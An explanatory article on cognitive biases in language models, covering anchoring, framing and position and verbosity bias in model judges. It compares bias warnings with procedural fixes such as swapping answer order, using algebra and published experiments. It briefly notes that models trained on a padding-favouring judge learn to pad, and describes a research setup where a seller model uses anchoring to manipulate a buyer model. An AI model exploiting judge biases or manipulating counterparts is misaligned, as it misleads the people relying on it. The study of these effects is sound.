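# Debiasing prompts and procedural fixes for cognitive biases and position bias in language-model judges

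## Cognitive biases, model judges and two kinds of remedy

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment in which something irrelevant to the right answer changes a person's response. Psychologists have documented such errors since the 1970s, and researchers have since found many of them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's numerical estimate can shift towards a figure that happens to appear earlier in the prompt (the text the model receives), and its advice can change when a user rewords the same facts. Developers also use language models to grade the output of other language models, and these judges may prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt or its length. A developer can respond in two broad ways, either by telling the model about the bias and asking it to avoid it, or by changing the procedure around the model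 so that the bias cancels out or a later calculation subtracts it.

### Anchors, frames and order

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number that came before it. The psychology article *What have I just done?* recounts an example in which people first say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than a given length, the anchor, and then estimate how long it is. People given an anchor of 2,000 miles make higher estimates than those given 70 miles.

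The design carries over to language models almost unchanged. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used it in two forms. In one, the model first states whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then gives its own figure. In the other, an unrelated sentence, "The slot machine stopped on 114", comes just before a question about the weight of a pelican. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares a prompt that contains an anchor with one that has none, to test whether the number has any effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites reports of anchoring-like effects in models' estimates, negotiations and decisions.

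A framing effect occurs when the same facts lead to different answers because they are worded differently. "The treatment saves 200 of 600 patients" and "With the treatment, 400 of 600 patients die" describe the same outcome. Yet people tend to prefer a sure option to a gamble when both are described as gains, and the gamble when the same options are described as losses.

An order effect is a change of answer when the same items come in a different sequence. According to the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*, students asked to guess the product of "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8" gave a median estimate of 512, while the median was 2,250 for students who saw the factors in reverse order. The correct answer is 40,320. The usual explanation is that people multiply the first few factors and then adjust upwards too little, so this order effect is also a case of anchoring. The categories overlap,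 and each can be tested with two versions of a prompt that should produce the same answer.

### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model used to score an output or pick the better of two. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The result is typically a score when there is one candidate, and can be a ranking or a choice when there are more.

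To score a single answer, the developer's software puts the question, the answer and grading instructions into one prompt. The judge replies, often with a few sentences of assessment followed by a number, such as 7 out of 10. The software extracts the number and averages these scores over many questions. For a comparison, the prompt contains the question and two answers, one after the other, and the judge returns a verdict of first, second or tie. The software then looks up which system wrote the answer in the winning position and credits that system with a win.

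*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring them one at a time. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences in quality and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge.

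Developers accept these drawbacks because the alternatives are worse. Human raters are slow and expensive, and an open-ended request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key for a program to check against. Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of an essay's quality. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That result did much to popularize the method, but some of any such agreement is due to chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, the question set from the 2023 work. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 85% of the pairs where humans had a preference, but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement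 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

Developers also use model judges to train new models. If a judge favours padded answers, a model trained on its judgements will learn to pad its answers.

Position bias is a model judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied it in 15 judges, for pairs and longer lists of answers. The preference can run in either direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, in which Claude Haiku 4.5's preference changed with the order of the two summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in just one. The other 113 fitted neither pattern. Yet Norman and colleagues found only a slight lean in the same model on MT-Bench, where the first answer's share of wins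 was about 4 percentage points from 50%. The two studies used different material and prompts, so a judge's position bias is probably not a fixed trait that a developer can look up once.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their extra content merits. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

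### Warnings, procedural fixes and what lies between

A warning is a sentence in the prompt that names a bias and asks the model to avoid it, or tells the model to disregard a cue. Examples are "Ignore the order of the answers" and "Do not let the number above influence your estimate."

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller examples of such warnings. Its position warning defines the bias and adds that "The position of outputs is arbitrary and carries NO information about quality." Its length warning includes the line "Do NOT penalize an answer for being short or concise." The prompt without either warning already contains a general instruction to avoid bias and stay objective, so the comparison shows only what a specific warning adds to a general one. The position warning also includes an instruction to reconsider if the judge finds itself leaning towards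 the first answer. This is sensible for a judge that tends to favour the first answer, but possibly harmful for one that already favours the second, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the summaries.

A procedural fix changes how the developer puts the question or combines the answers, and does not rely on the model to correct itself. The standard example is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Suppose the judge sees answer X followed by answer Y and picks the first, then sees Y followed by X and again picks the first. It has picked each answer once, so the developer records a tie. Zheng and colleagues proposed this rule, swap-and-tie, as the conservative option. Their alternative, which needs only one call per pair, is to assign positions at random. This corrects no individual verdict, but over many comparisons it spreads the error evenly over both systems.

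Order averaging keeps more detail than swap-and-tie. If the judge gives X an 80% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second, the average is 60%, so X still wins narrowly. Both methods double the number of calls. To fix anchoring, one can delete the anchor number from the prompt, or ask once with a high anchor and once with a low one and combine the two estimates.

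Two other techniques fall between a warning and a procedural fix. One is self-review, in which the model checks its first judgment for bias and may revise it. In the version Yin and colleagues tested, the model receives its earlier verdict and a definition of the bias, and writes an analysis that ends in "Yes" or "No". It then judges the pair again with that analysis in its input. The extra pass changes the procedure, but the correction still depends on the model detecting the bias in its own verdict, and it is instructed to answer "No" in ambiguous cases.

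Step-by-step reasoning, in which the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, also changes the procedure and need not mention bias. It is meant to make the judge rely less on superficial cues by working through the content, but it does not always succeed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared pairwise judgments in the two orders and found that dropping the written reasoning always reduced the mean squared gap between them, which gives large swings more weight, though the average gap sometimes grew.

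### Three measures

The anchoring index expresses how far answers move relative to how far the anchors are apart:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, a model estimates the number of lighthouses on a coast. Its median answer over many runs is 250 after an anchor of 100 and 450 after an anchor of 900. The answers differ by 200 and the anchors by 800, so the index is 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did.

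Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the measure in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that "high" and "low" meant roughly the same thing for every question. Huang and colleagues put the usual human score at about 0.4 to 0.6. They also take the absolute value of the index. The drawback is that a model that moves away from the anchor gets a positive score, and random differences between the two medians no longer cancel in the average over questions.

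Swap consistency is the share of pairs for which a judge picks the same answer in both orders:

swap consistency = pairs with the same answer preferred in both orders ÷ all pairs

If a judge compares 100 pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time, and picks the same text both times in 80 of them, its swap consistency is 0.80. This figure doesn't show whether the judge favours one position. In the other 20 pairs, it might always have picked whichever answer came first, or its picks might have split evenly between first and second. Only the former is a clear case of position bias. Shi and colleagues therefore report preference fairness, which measures the lean towards one position, alongside consistency. They also track repetition stability, because a judge that gives erratic verdicts will sometimes reverse itself after a swap for reasons unrelated to order.

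Repeating a comparison in the same order can't replace swapping the answers, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but chose the first answer at rates more than 10 percentage points from 50%.

The signed bias score comes from Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of remedies by an independent researcher who shares his title with Shi and colleagues. It applies to pairs in which neither answer deserves to win:

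signed bias score = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

The target is the answer with the suspected cue, for instance the longer one. If a judge sees 50 such pairs and picks the longer answer 25 times, the shorter one 10 times and a tie 15 times, the score is 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30. A change of sign after an adjustment shows over-correction, meaning that the adjustment was large enough to create the opposite bias. For example, if the same judge picks the longer answer 8 times and the shorter one 20 times after a warning about length, the score becomes 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24, which is a bias toward shorter answers.

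A position-bias score depends on the pairs used to measure it. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found scores no larger than 0.04, but a tie is easy to spot when the answers are identical. A judge that is neutral on such pairs can still be swayed by order when two different answers are close in quality. On real pairs from MT-Bench, swap-and-tie left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in about a third of cases, compared with an eighth when the prompt also required reasoning and a scoring rubric. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer disagreements between the two orders.

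### When a shift is not an error

Position bias is the easy case because the order of the answers contains no information about quality if the developer shuffles them. A verdict that depends on the order is therefore wrong in at least one of the two orders. Numbers and length are harder cases because they often carry information.

Some of the questions that Lou and Sun (2024) put to GPT models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* use hints that can be legitimate evidence. One asks for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The model is told that it was 68°F a week earlier, and then sees either Tom's prediction of 60°F or Sally's of 76°F. If Tom is a competent forecaster, it is reasonable to give a lower estimate after seeing his prediction. Another question asks for Tesla's share price and gives the previous Tuesday's low or high as the hint. A stock's recent price is about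 the best guide to its price next week. A model that ignored such hints would have a lower anchoring index but might well forecast worse. The example of the slot machine and the pelican is a cleaner test because no change in the estimate would be justified.

Length raises the same problem for judges, because a fuller answer is often a better one. Soumik separates length from completeness with two sets of pairs. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer answer is the shorter one padded to about 2.8 times its length without new facts. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter answer is the longer one cut to roughly 40%, so the longer answer is more complete. Llama 3.3 70B had a signed score of +0.44 on the padded pairs and chose the complete answer in 88% of the truncated ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and 96%, which suggests that it rewarded content and slightly penalised filler. These numbers need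 some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding and the article still contains a claim that all the judges preferred brevity, left over from an analysis that had confused the longer answer with the answer in the first slot.

Without this kind of separation, a test can miss the bias. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias on ordinary MT-Bench pairs as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found almost none, with a correlation of 0.001 for the same Llama model. In ordinary pairs, length varies together with accuracy, style and other things that affect the verdict, so a judge with a near-zero correlation may still prefer the padded answer when padding is the only difference.

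A test can also reward over-correction. Yin and colleagues attached fabricated citations only to wrong answers and counted how often the judge chose the correct answer. A judge biased against citations would therefore score very well. The test would also need pairs in which the answer with the citation is correct, to distinguish better judgment from this bias.

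## What a warning and a swap can each correct in theory

In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed psychological research on warnings about bias and set out what a person needs to undo an unwanted influence on a judgment. The person must be aware of the bias and want to correct it. They must also know which way and how far it pushed the judgment, and have enough control over their response to move it back by that amount. For example, someone who has just seen a high number may suspect that it raised their estimate but not know whether it added 10 or 200.

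In the passage of their review reprinted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that awareness eliminated the bias in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. Research on belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, is also inconsistent. In the first experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, the bias persisted even though the instructions stressed logical necessity, contrary to the result of a similar 1992 experiment.

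### Warning people about an anchor

An experiment in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) is probably the closest human counterpart to a warning in a prompt. The researchers asked 408 psychology students how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most of the students first copied down an ID number and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower than the ID number. The ID numbers were supposedly random but were always close to 1,930. Students who saw no ID number gave a mean estimate of 219.

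Several groups also read a warning that a number in people's heads can influence their answers to later questions, with a request to be careful not to let this happen. Some versions included the correct statement that large numbers push estimates up. When students read one of these before comparing the ID number with the number of physicians, their mean estimates were 487, 539 and 501, depending on the wording and timing. Another group read, incorrectly, that large numbers push estimates down, and its mean estimate was 641.

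All the groups that saw the ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, whatever warning they read. No two of the groups that saw the number differed significantly from each other, but the wrong-direction group did differ significantly from the three correct-direction groups combined. Stating the direction therefore seems to have had some effect, though far too little to remove the bias.

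One group read the warning only after giving an estimate and could then revise their answer, which resembles self-review in a language model. The group's mean was 745 before the warning. Students lowered their estimates significantly after reading it, but the revised mean was still well above that of the students who saw no number.

Even the partial success is hard to interpret. Students may have lowered their estimates because the warning implied that they should. Wilson and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the answers were anonymous. No group read a warning without seeing an anchor, so we can't tell whether the same text would also have lowered estimates that weren't too high. An experiment on language models can easily include that control.

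The students were also poor judges of their own bias. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant the ID number had no effect, they rated its influence on themselves at 5.23 on average and on others at 5.53. Those who reported no effect on themselves still gave a mean estimate of 365. A procedure that asks people to adjust only if they detect a bias would have missed most of these cases.

Motivation alone did no better. In another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 58 students could win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer to one question, which for some was the one about physicians and for others a later one about varieties of rice. The prize had no detectable effect on the strength of the anchor, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

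People can also adjust too far. In priming experiments, exposure to a personality trait in one task influences participants' impression of someone in the next. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) reminded some participants of the first task just before they gave their impression and, according to Wilson and colleagues, these participants moved too far away from the trait. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people expect a primed trait to sway them but don't believe that an arbitrary number could. If this is right, people who are aware of a possible influence correct too much for a primed trait and too little for an arbitrary number, because they rely on their own theories about the size of the effect.

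### A task instead of a goal

Telling people to be unbiased gives them a goal but no method. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to consider the opposite, or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more in both experiments.

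The instruction to consider the opposite avoids part of the problem that Wilson and Brekke identified. A person looking for reasons why a first impression might be wrong does not need to know how large the bias is, and the impression itself determines the direction of the search. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the technique also reduced anchoring when experts listed arguments against the number they had seen. In their second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. That suggests that considering the opposite has a separate effect in the other direction, which need not be the same size as the anchor's.

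Experiments on effort show most clearly why direction matters. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) gave 249 students ten questions with anchors. They told some students whether each answer was above or below its anchor, for instance that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles, and left the others to decide for themselves. Within each group, some students could win $100 for the most accurate estimates overall. The anchoring index, here calculated from mean rather than median estimates, averaged 0.32 for students who knew the direction and 0.51 for those who didn't. The prize lowered the index on all ten questions when students knew the direction, but had no significant effect when they didn't.

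The reason seems to be that people often don't know which way to correct. Simmons and colleagues asked another group of students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, with an anchor of 1,200 miles, and then asked whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Only 27% of those who hadn't learned which way to adjust from the anchor thought they had moved too little, compared with 51% of those who had. Someone who thinks they have gone too far will move back towards the anchor when they try harder.

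A later experiment, with 225 people in the final analysis, found this pattern. Participants were expected to start from normal human body temperature and could revise their first answer for a chance to win a gift card. Estimates of the highest temperature ever recorded in a human moved an average of 0.24 standard deviations further from that starting point. Estimates of a bobcat's body temperature, which is not obviously higher or lower than a human's, moved 0.21 standard deviations closer to it.

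These results probably overstate what a warning could achieve. Students in the first experiment learned whether the correct answer was above or below the anchor, which ruled out guesses on the wrong side. A developer writing a prompt usually doesn't have that information about the answer. A general warning can supply at most the direction of the bias, as in the phone book experiment.

Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. Simmons and colleagues argue that people start from an anchor and deliberately adjust away from it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a formal version of this account, which predicts that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor. They report no evidence for adjustment in one direction. The disagreement matters little here because a correction of the wrong size leaves a bias under either account.

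These experiments also cannot show how a language model will respond to a warning. The warning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, and its effect may have little in common with a student's effort to be careful. Whatever the mechanism, a warning removes a bias only if it shifts the model's answers in the right direction and by the right amount. For position bias, a little algebra makes this requirement precise and shows how a swap avoids it.

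### How a swap separates preference from position

The algebra is simplest in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.73 to log-odds of about 1. On this scale, one can add influences without ever getting a probability above 1. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.69, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

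Let d be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and let b be its pull towards whichever answer comes first. A negative b means a pull towards the second answer. The log-odds that the judge chooses the first answer are then:

A first: d + b

B first: −d + b

The sign of d changes because the first answer is now B, while b stays the same because it belongs to the position. Half the difference between the two lines is d, and half their sum is b:

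½[(d + b) − (−d + b)] = d

½[(d + b) + (−d + b)] = b

The developer doesn't need to know in advance how strong the position bias is, or even which position the judge favours.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to separate position bias from preference in 21 judges, with more than 410,000 judgments across both orders. It also proves that a developer can sometimes estimate b without showing any pair twice. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and sees the first-named answer first each time. If every answer has a fixed score and each preference is the difference between two scores, the three preferences add up to zero, so the three log-odds of choosing the first answer add up to 3b. This saves calls, but it assumes that b is the same for all three pairs, whereas an ordinary swap needs no information from other pairs.

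For example, a judge might have a modest preference for A (d = 0.5) and a stronger bias towards the first position (b = 0.8). Its log-odds of choosing A are 1.3 when A comes first and −0.3 when A comes second. The table shows the judge's probabilities of choosing A before and after a warning that lowers b by 1.1.

| | No warning (b = 0.8) | After the warning (b = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A when A is first | 0.79 | 0.55 |
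| Probability of choosing A when A is second | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Probability from the averaged log-odds | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Swap-and-tie | Tie | A wins |

The last row assumes that the judge always returns its more likely verdict. Without the warning, it picks whichever answer comes first, so the result is a tie under the rule. If its verdicts instead vary from run to run with the probabilities in the table, A wins about a third of swapped comparisons, B wins about an eighth, and the rest are ties.

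Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give almost the same result here, but the gap grows with the bias. With d = 0.5 and b = 3, averaging probabilities gives 0.52, while averaging log-odds gives a probability of 0.62. In this model, the average probability is above 0.5 exactly when d is positive, so it always identifies the right winner but understates the preference. This matters for rankings because developers often turn pairwise results into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which treats the log-odds of a win as the difference between two scores. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit that model when b is not zero, so they remove b on the log-odds scale first.

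Log-odds can be awkward to obtain, however, because some providers don't reveal the probabilities behind a verdict, and a developer then has to estimate them from repeated runs. If the judge picks the same answer in every run, the estimated log-odds are infinite, but averaging the probabilities still works.

### What a warning has to get right

In the example, the warning over-corrects a bias of 0.8 towards the first position, leaving a smaller bias of 0.3 towards the second. More generally, a warning that lowers b by w leaves a bias of b − w, which is smaller in size than b only if w has the same sign as b and is less than twice its size. For this judge, any reduction between 0 and 1.6 would help, and a reduction of exactly 0.8 would remove the bias.

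The same warning could increase bias elsewhere. If it also lowers b by 1.1 in a judge with b = 0.2, the bias becomes −0.9, more than four times as large. In a judge that already favours the second answer, with b = −0.8, the bias becomes −1.9, and the judge would choose the second of two equally good answers 87% of the time, up from 69%. Even for one judge, the bias can differ between tests, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

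The wording of a warning doesn't determine w either. "Ignore the order of the answers" contains no number, and its effect may differ from model to model. To check whether the effect is right, a developer has to test the judge in both orders, with and without the warning. But judging in both orders already removes the bias from those pairs. The main advantage of a warning is then that, if it works on a test set, later pairs need only one call each instead of two, as long as they resemble the test pairs.

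A swap doesn't depend on the direction or size of the position bias. It requires only that the pull towards the first position be equally strong whichever answer is there. A warning and a swap can also work together. In the table, the averages hardly change after the warning, but swap-and-tie now produces a winner because the remaining bias is smaller than the preference. Even a warning that over-corrects can therefore reduce the number of ties. The warning must leave d unchanged, though. If it changes how the judge weighs the content of the answers, that change will appear in both orders and the swap won't remove it.

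### What a swap leaves in place

Swap-and-tie often discards a real preference. A wins in both orders only if d + b is positive and −d + b is negative, which means d must be greater than both b and −b. The rule therefore returns a winner only when the preference is larger in magnitude than the position bias. If a judge has b = 5, nearly every pair will end in a tie, however many pairs it sees. Those ties are fair to both systems, but they give almost no information about which one is better.

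Order averaging can recover the preference in principle, but it takes many runs when the bias is strong. With d = 0.5 and b = 5, the judge chooses A 99.6% of the time when A is first and 1.1% of the time when A is second, which averages to 50.3%. A developer who sees only verdicts would need more than 1,200 runs in each order for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors. In practice, finding another judge would be better.

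The swap does not correct verbosity bias. Suppose A is worse than B on content by 0.2 but is longer, and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.7 in A's favour. The judge's overall preference for A is then 0.5, as in the example above. A is still the longer answer when it moves to second place, and the calculation removes only the effect of position, so it recovers d = 0.5 and the worse answer wins. To correct for length, a developer needs different evidence, such as a regression over many verdicts that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

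A similar problem arises with other cues. To cancel a cue, the developer needs a second version of the prompt in which the cue has an equal and opposite effect and nothing else changes. Reversing the order of two answers comes close to this, but showing a high anchor and a low one may not. Using opposed anchors is related to Lou and Sun's advice to collect hints from several angles. Wilson and colleagues note that high anchors had larger effects than low ones in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiments, perhaps because many estimates have more room to rise than to fall. The average of the estimates made with each anchor would then still be too high.

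Symmetry can fail for position bias as well. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Variation between pairs affects methods that estimate one b from many pairs and subtract it everywhere, but not an ordinary swap, which estimates b separately for each pair.

What undermines the swap is a difference within a pair. Suppose the pull towards the first position is b₁ when A is there and b₂ when B is there. Half the difference between the two log-odds is now:

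d + ½(b₁ − b₂)

If the judge slightly prefers B, so that d = −0.1, but b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 0.2, the result is +0.2 and A wins. This could happen if a long and confident answer makes a stronger impression when the judge reads it first. Comparing the two orders can't reveal the problem, because they give two measurements for three unknowns. A swap finds the judge's average preference over the two orders, which equals d only if the symmetry assumption holds.

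Repeating the comparison in a single order removes only the random variation between runs. In the example, the share of verdicts for A settles at 0.79 when A comes first, and no number of repeats will bring it closer to 0.62. A majority vote can make the wrong verdict more likely. If the judge prefers B by 0.5 in log-odds but A comes first, the log-odds of choosing A rise to 0.3, and a single run picks A 57% of the time. The majority of 101 runs picks A about 93% of the time, so the developer gets a wrong answer that looks reliable.

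## Experiments that plant an anchor in the question

Once an experiment has shown that a planted number moves a model's answers, researchers can add a warning or change the procedure and check whether the effect shrinks. Most of the detailed tests of remedies used models from 2023 to early 2025, which developers have since replaced, so the figures don't describe current models. Newer experiments focus more on when a model follows an anchor than on how to stop it.

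### Instructions to ignore a hint

Lou and Sun tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Their 62 questions came from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like stock prices, flight times and the weather. Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had used the same questions to study anchoring in human players. Each question has three hints. The first is usually a relevant fact, such as last week's temperature, and appears in every prompt. The other two are a low and a high anchor. A prompt includes one of them, or neither in the control condition. Each model answered 30 times per condition.

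The answers usually moved towards whichever anchor the model saw. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players. The effect was strongest on 12 questions in which the anchor was another person's forecast. Lou and Sun call these forecasts expert hints, although the hints introduce the forecaster only with phrases like "Tom from PTF" (the initials of the game). On seven of the 12 questions, GPT-4o's average answers moved at least 95% as far as the hints did.

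The researchers tested remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with these 12 questions. Four of the remedies left the hint in place but instructed the model to reason step by step, set out general principles first, ignore the hint, or reflect on its answer and correct it. Question 8 is about the temperature in Ottawa, with forecasts of 60°F and 76°F. The table shows the gap between the average answers after the two forecasts, which would be 16 degrees if the model copied them.

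| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15.33 | 12.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.86 | 15.00 |
| Principles first | 14.82 | 15.50 |
| Ignore the hint | 15.57 | 13.93 |
| Reflection | 14.86 | 14.96 |

The instruction to ignore the hint made the gap slightly wider in both models. Over all 12 questions, it widened GPT-4o's gap on nine and narrowed it on three. It widened GPT-4's gap on five, narrowed it on six and left it unchanged to two decimal places on one. Reflection did a little better, narrowing the gap on eight questions for GPT-4o and nine for GPT-4, but usually by less than 15%.

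None of the four remedies came close to removing the effect, and the data aren't enough to rank them. Lou and Sun nearly always found a difference between answers after the high and low hints, whichever remedy was used. They didn't test whether any remedy changed the size of the gap, and differences as small as those on question 8 may be due to chance.

The instruction's wording may also have made it less effective. It tells the model that "the hint part contains an answer from a PTF expert" and asks it to ignore "it". This gives Tom a credential he doesn't have in the ordinary prompt, and leaves unclear whether the model should ignore only his forecast or last week's temperature as well. The prompt also asks the model to explain its principles, so it combines two remedies. A better instruction might have helped more, but Lou and Sun cite a similar result from Jeremy Nguyen, who found on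 five finance questions that telling a model to ignore the previous conversation did not consistently reduce anchoring.

A developer who can identify the hint precisely enough to tell the model to ignore it can usually have the software delete it instead, which restores the control prompt exactly. Telling the model to ignore the hint is only worth considering when the number has to stay, for example because it is in a document the model needs for other reasons.

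### Both hints in one prompt

The fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both hints at once. On question 8, its average answer was 68.53 with both hints and 68.00 with neither. On eight of the 12 questions, one hint was above the no-hint answer and the other was below it. On all eight, the answer with both hints was close to the answer with neither.

We can't tell from Question 8 how this works, because the midpoint of 60 and 76 is 68, which is also last week's temperature. GPT-4 could have averaged the forecasts or disregarded them and got about the same result. Question 12 is more informative. GPT-4 answered 3,078 with neither hint. With one hint at a time and step-by-step reasoning, its answers averaged about 2,695 and 3,738, so a developer who asked twice and averaged would have got 3,216. With both hints in the same prompt, GPT-4 answered 3,078, the same as with neither.

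Putting both hints in the prompt fails as a remedy when both shift the answer in the same direction. On question 11, GPT-4 answered 16 with neither hint and averaged 19.50 after one and 22.76 after the other, which suggests that both hints were above 16. With both in the prompt it answered 22, so the second hint did not bring the estimate back toward 16. The same pattern appeared on three other questions, including question 6, where the answer nearly doubled from 234,700 to about 453,500.

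Opposed anchors therefore cancel only if they lie on either side of the answer the model would have given without them. To choose such a pair, a developer has to know that answer already, which makes the anchors unnecessary. The method makes more sense when the hints are real information from several people, because deleting them would be wasteful and a second opinion is useful in its own right.

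It is also unclear whether 22 was a worse answer than 16. Lou and Sun treat the no-hint answer as the "bias-free" benchmark and measure how far the other answers depart from it. They don't compare any of the answers with the actual outcome. If the outcome of question 11 was 21, the hints improved the forecast, and a remedy that returned the answer to 16 would have made the forecast worse.

### Buyers who know the seller's tactic

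A seller may name a number to gain from its effect as an anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of language models haggle over 161 items from a collection of online bargaining dialogues. In one condition, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and instructed it to open above the target price. In another, the buyer's prompt also explained that the seller would do this. Each condition had 322 negotiations, two per item, with randomly assigned personalities.

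The researchers measured how well the buyer did with a utility score. The score is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price and 0 at a maximum acceptable price, which they set at 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, so the maximum was $2,244:

buyer's utility = (2,244 − agreed price) ÷ (2,244 − 1,530)

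In the ordinary negotiation, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two sides settled on $2,150, for a utility of 0.13. When the seller used the tactic, it opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450, for a utility of −0.29. The models never saw the maximum, so a negative score does not mean that the buyer broke an instruction.

The table shows the buyers' average utility when buyer and seller were the same model. The last column shows the share of the loss that the warning recovered. For GPT-4, the tactic lowered utility by 0.54 and the warning restored 0.13, or 24% of the loss.

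| Model | Ordinary seller | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 49% |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant. The warning helped every model but undid at most about half the damage. A correct warning also left a large bias in the phone book experiment.

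The experiment probably overstates the warning's effect, because the buyer's prompt also advised the buyer to stay focused on its target price, answer with a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price. This advice might make a buyer bargain harder whether or not the seller used an anchor. To test this, Takenami and colleagues would have needed to pair an advised buyer with an ordinary seller.

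Some of the loss may have causes other than bias. The buyer can learn something about what the seller hopes to get from the opening price. Two parties who make concessions in turn will also tend to settle higher if one of them starts higher, even if neither misjudges what the item is worth. And to keep negotiations from breaking down, the researchers wrote in the buyer's prompt that it could pay more for a really good item.

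After each negotiation, the models filled in a satisfaction questionnaire. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher average ratings when the seller had used the tactic, although they had paid more. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 GPT-4o negotiations and found higher buyer satisfaction in 32 of them. They suggest that the buyer counts the seller's concession from a high opening price as a success. A self-review that begins by asking the model whether it got a good deal could easily miss the higher price.

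The researchers also tested two models that write out long reasoning before they reply, o1 and QwQ. Against the same GPT-4o seller, o1 lost 0.40 in utility to the tactic without a warning, about as much as GPT-4o, which lost 0.38. With the warning, o1 lost 0.20 and GPT-4o lost 0.32. QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 without a warning and nothing with one. Qwen2.5 itself lost 0.41 without a warning and 0.20 with one.

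Reasoning by itself therefore helped one of the two models, and reasoning with advice helped both. This may be because these models were better at following the advice, for example by holding out for a lower price. The anchor may still have affected QwQ despite its zero loss, since harder bargaining could have offset the effect.

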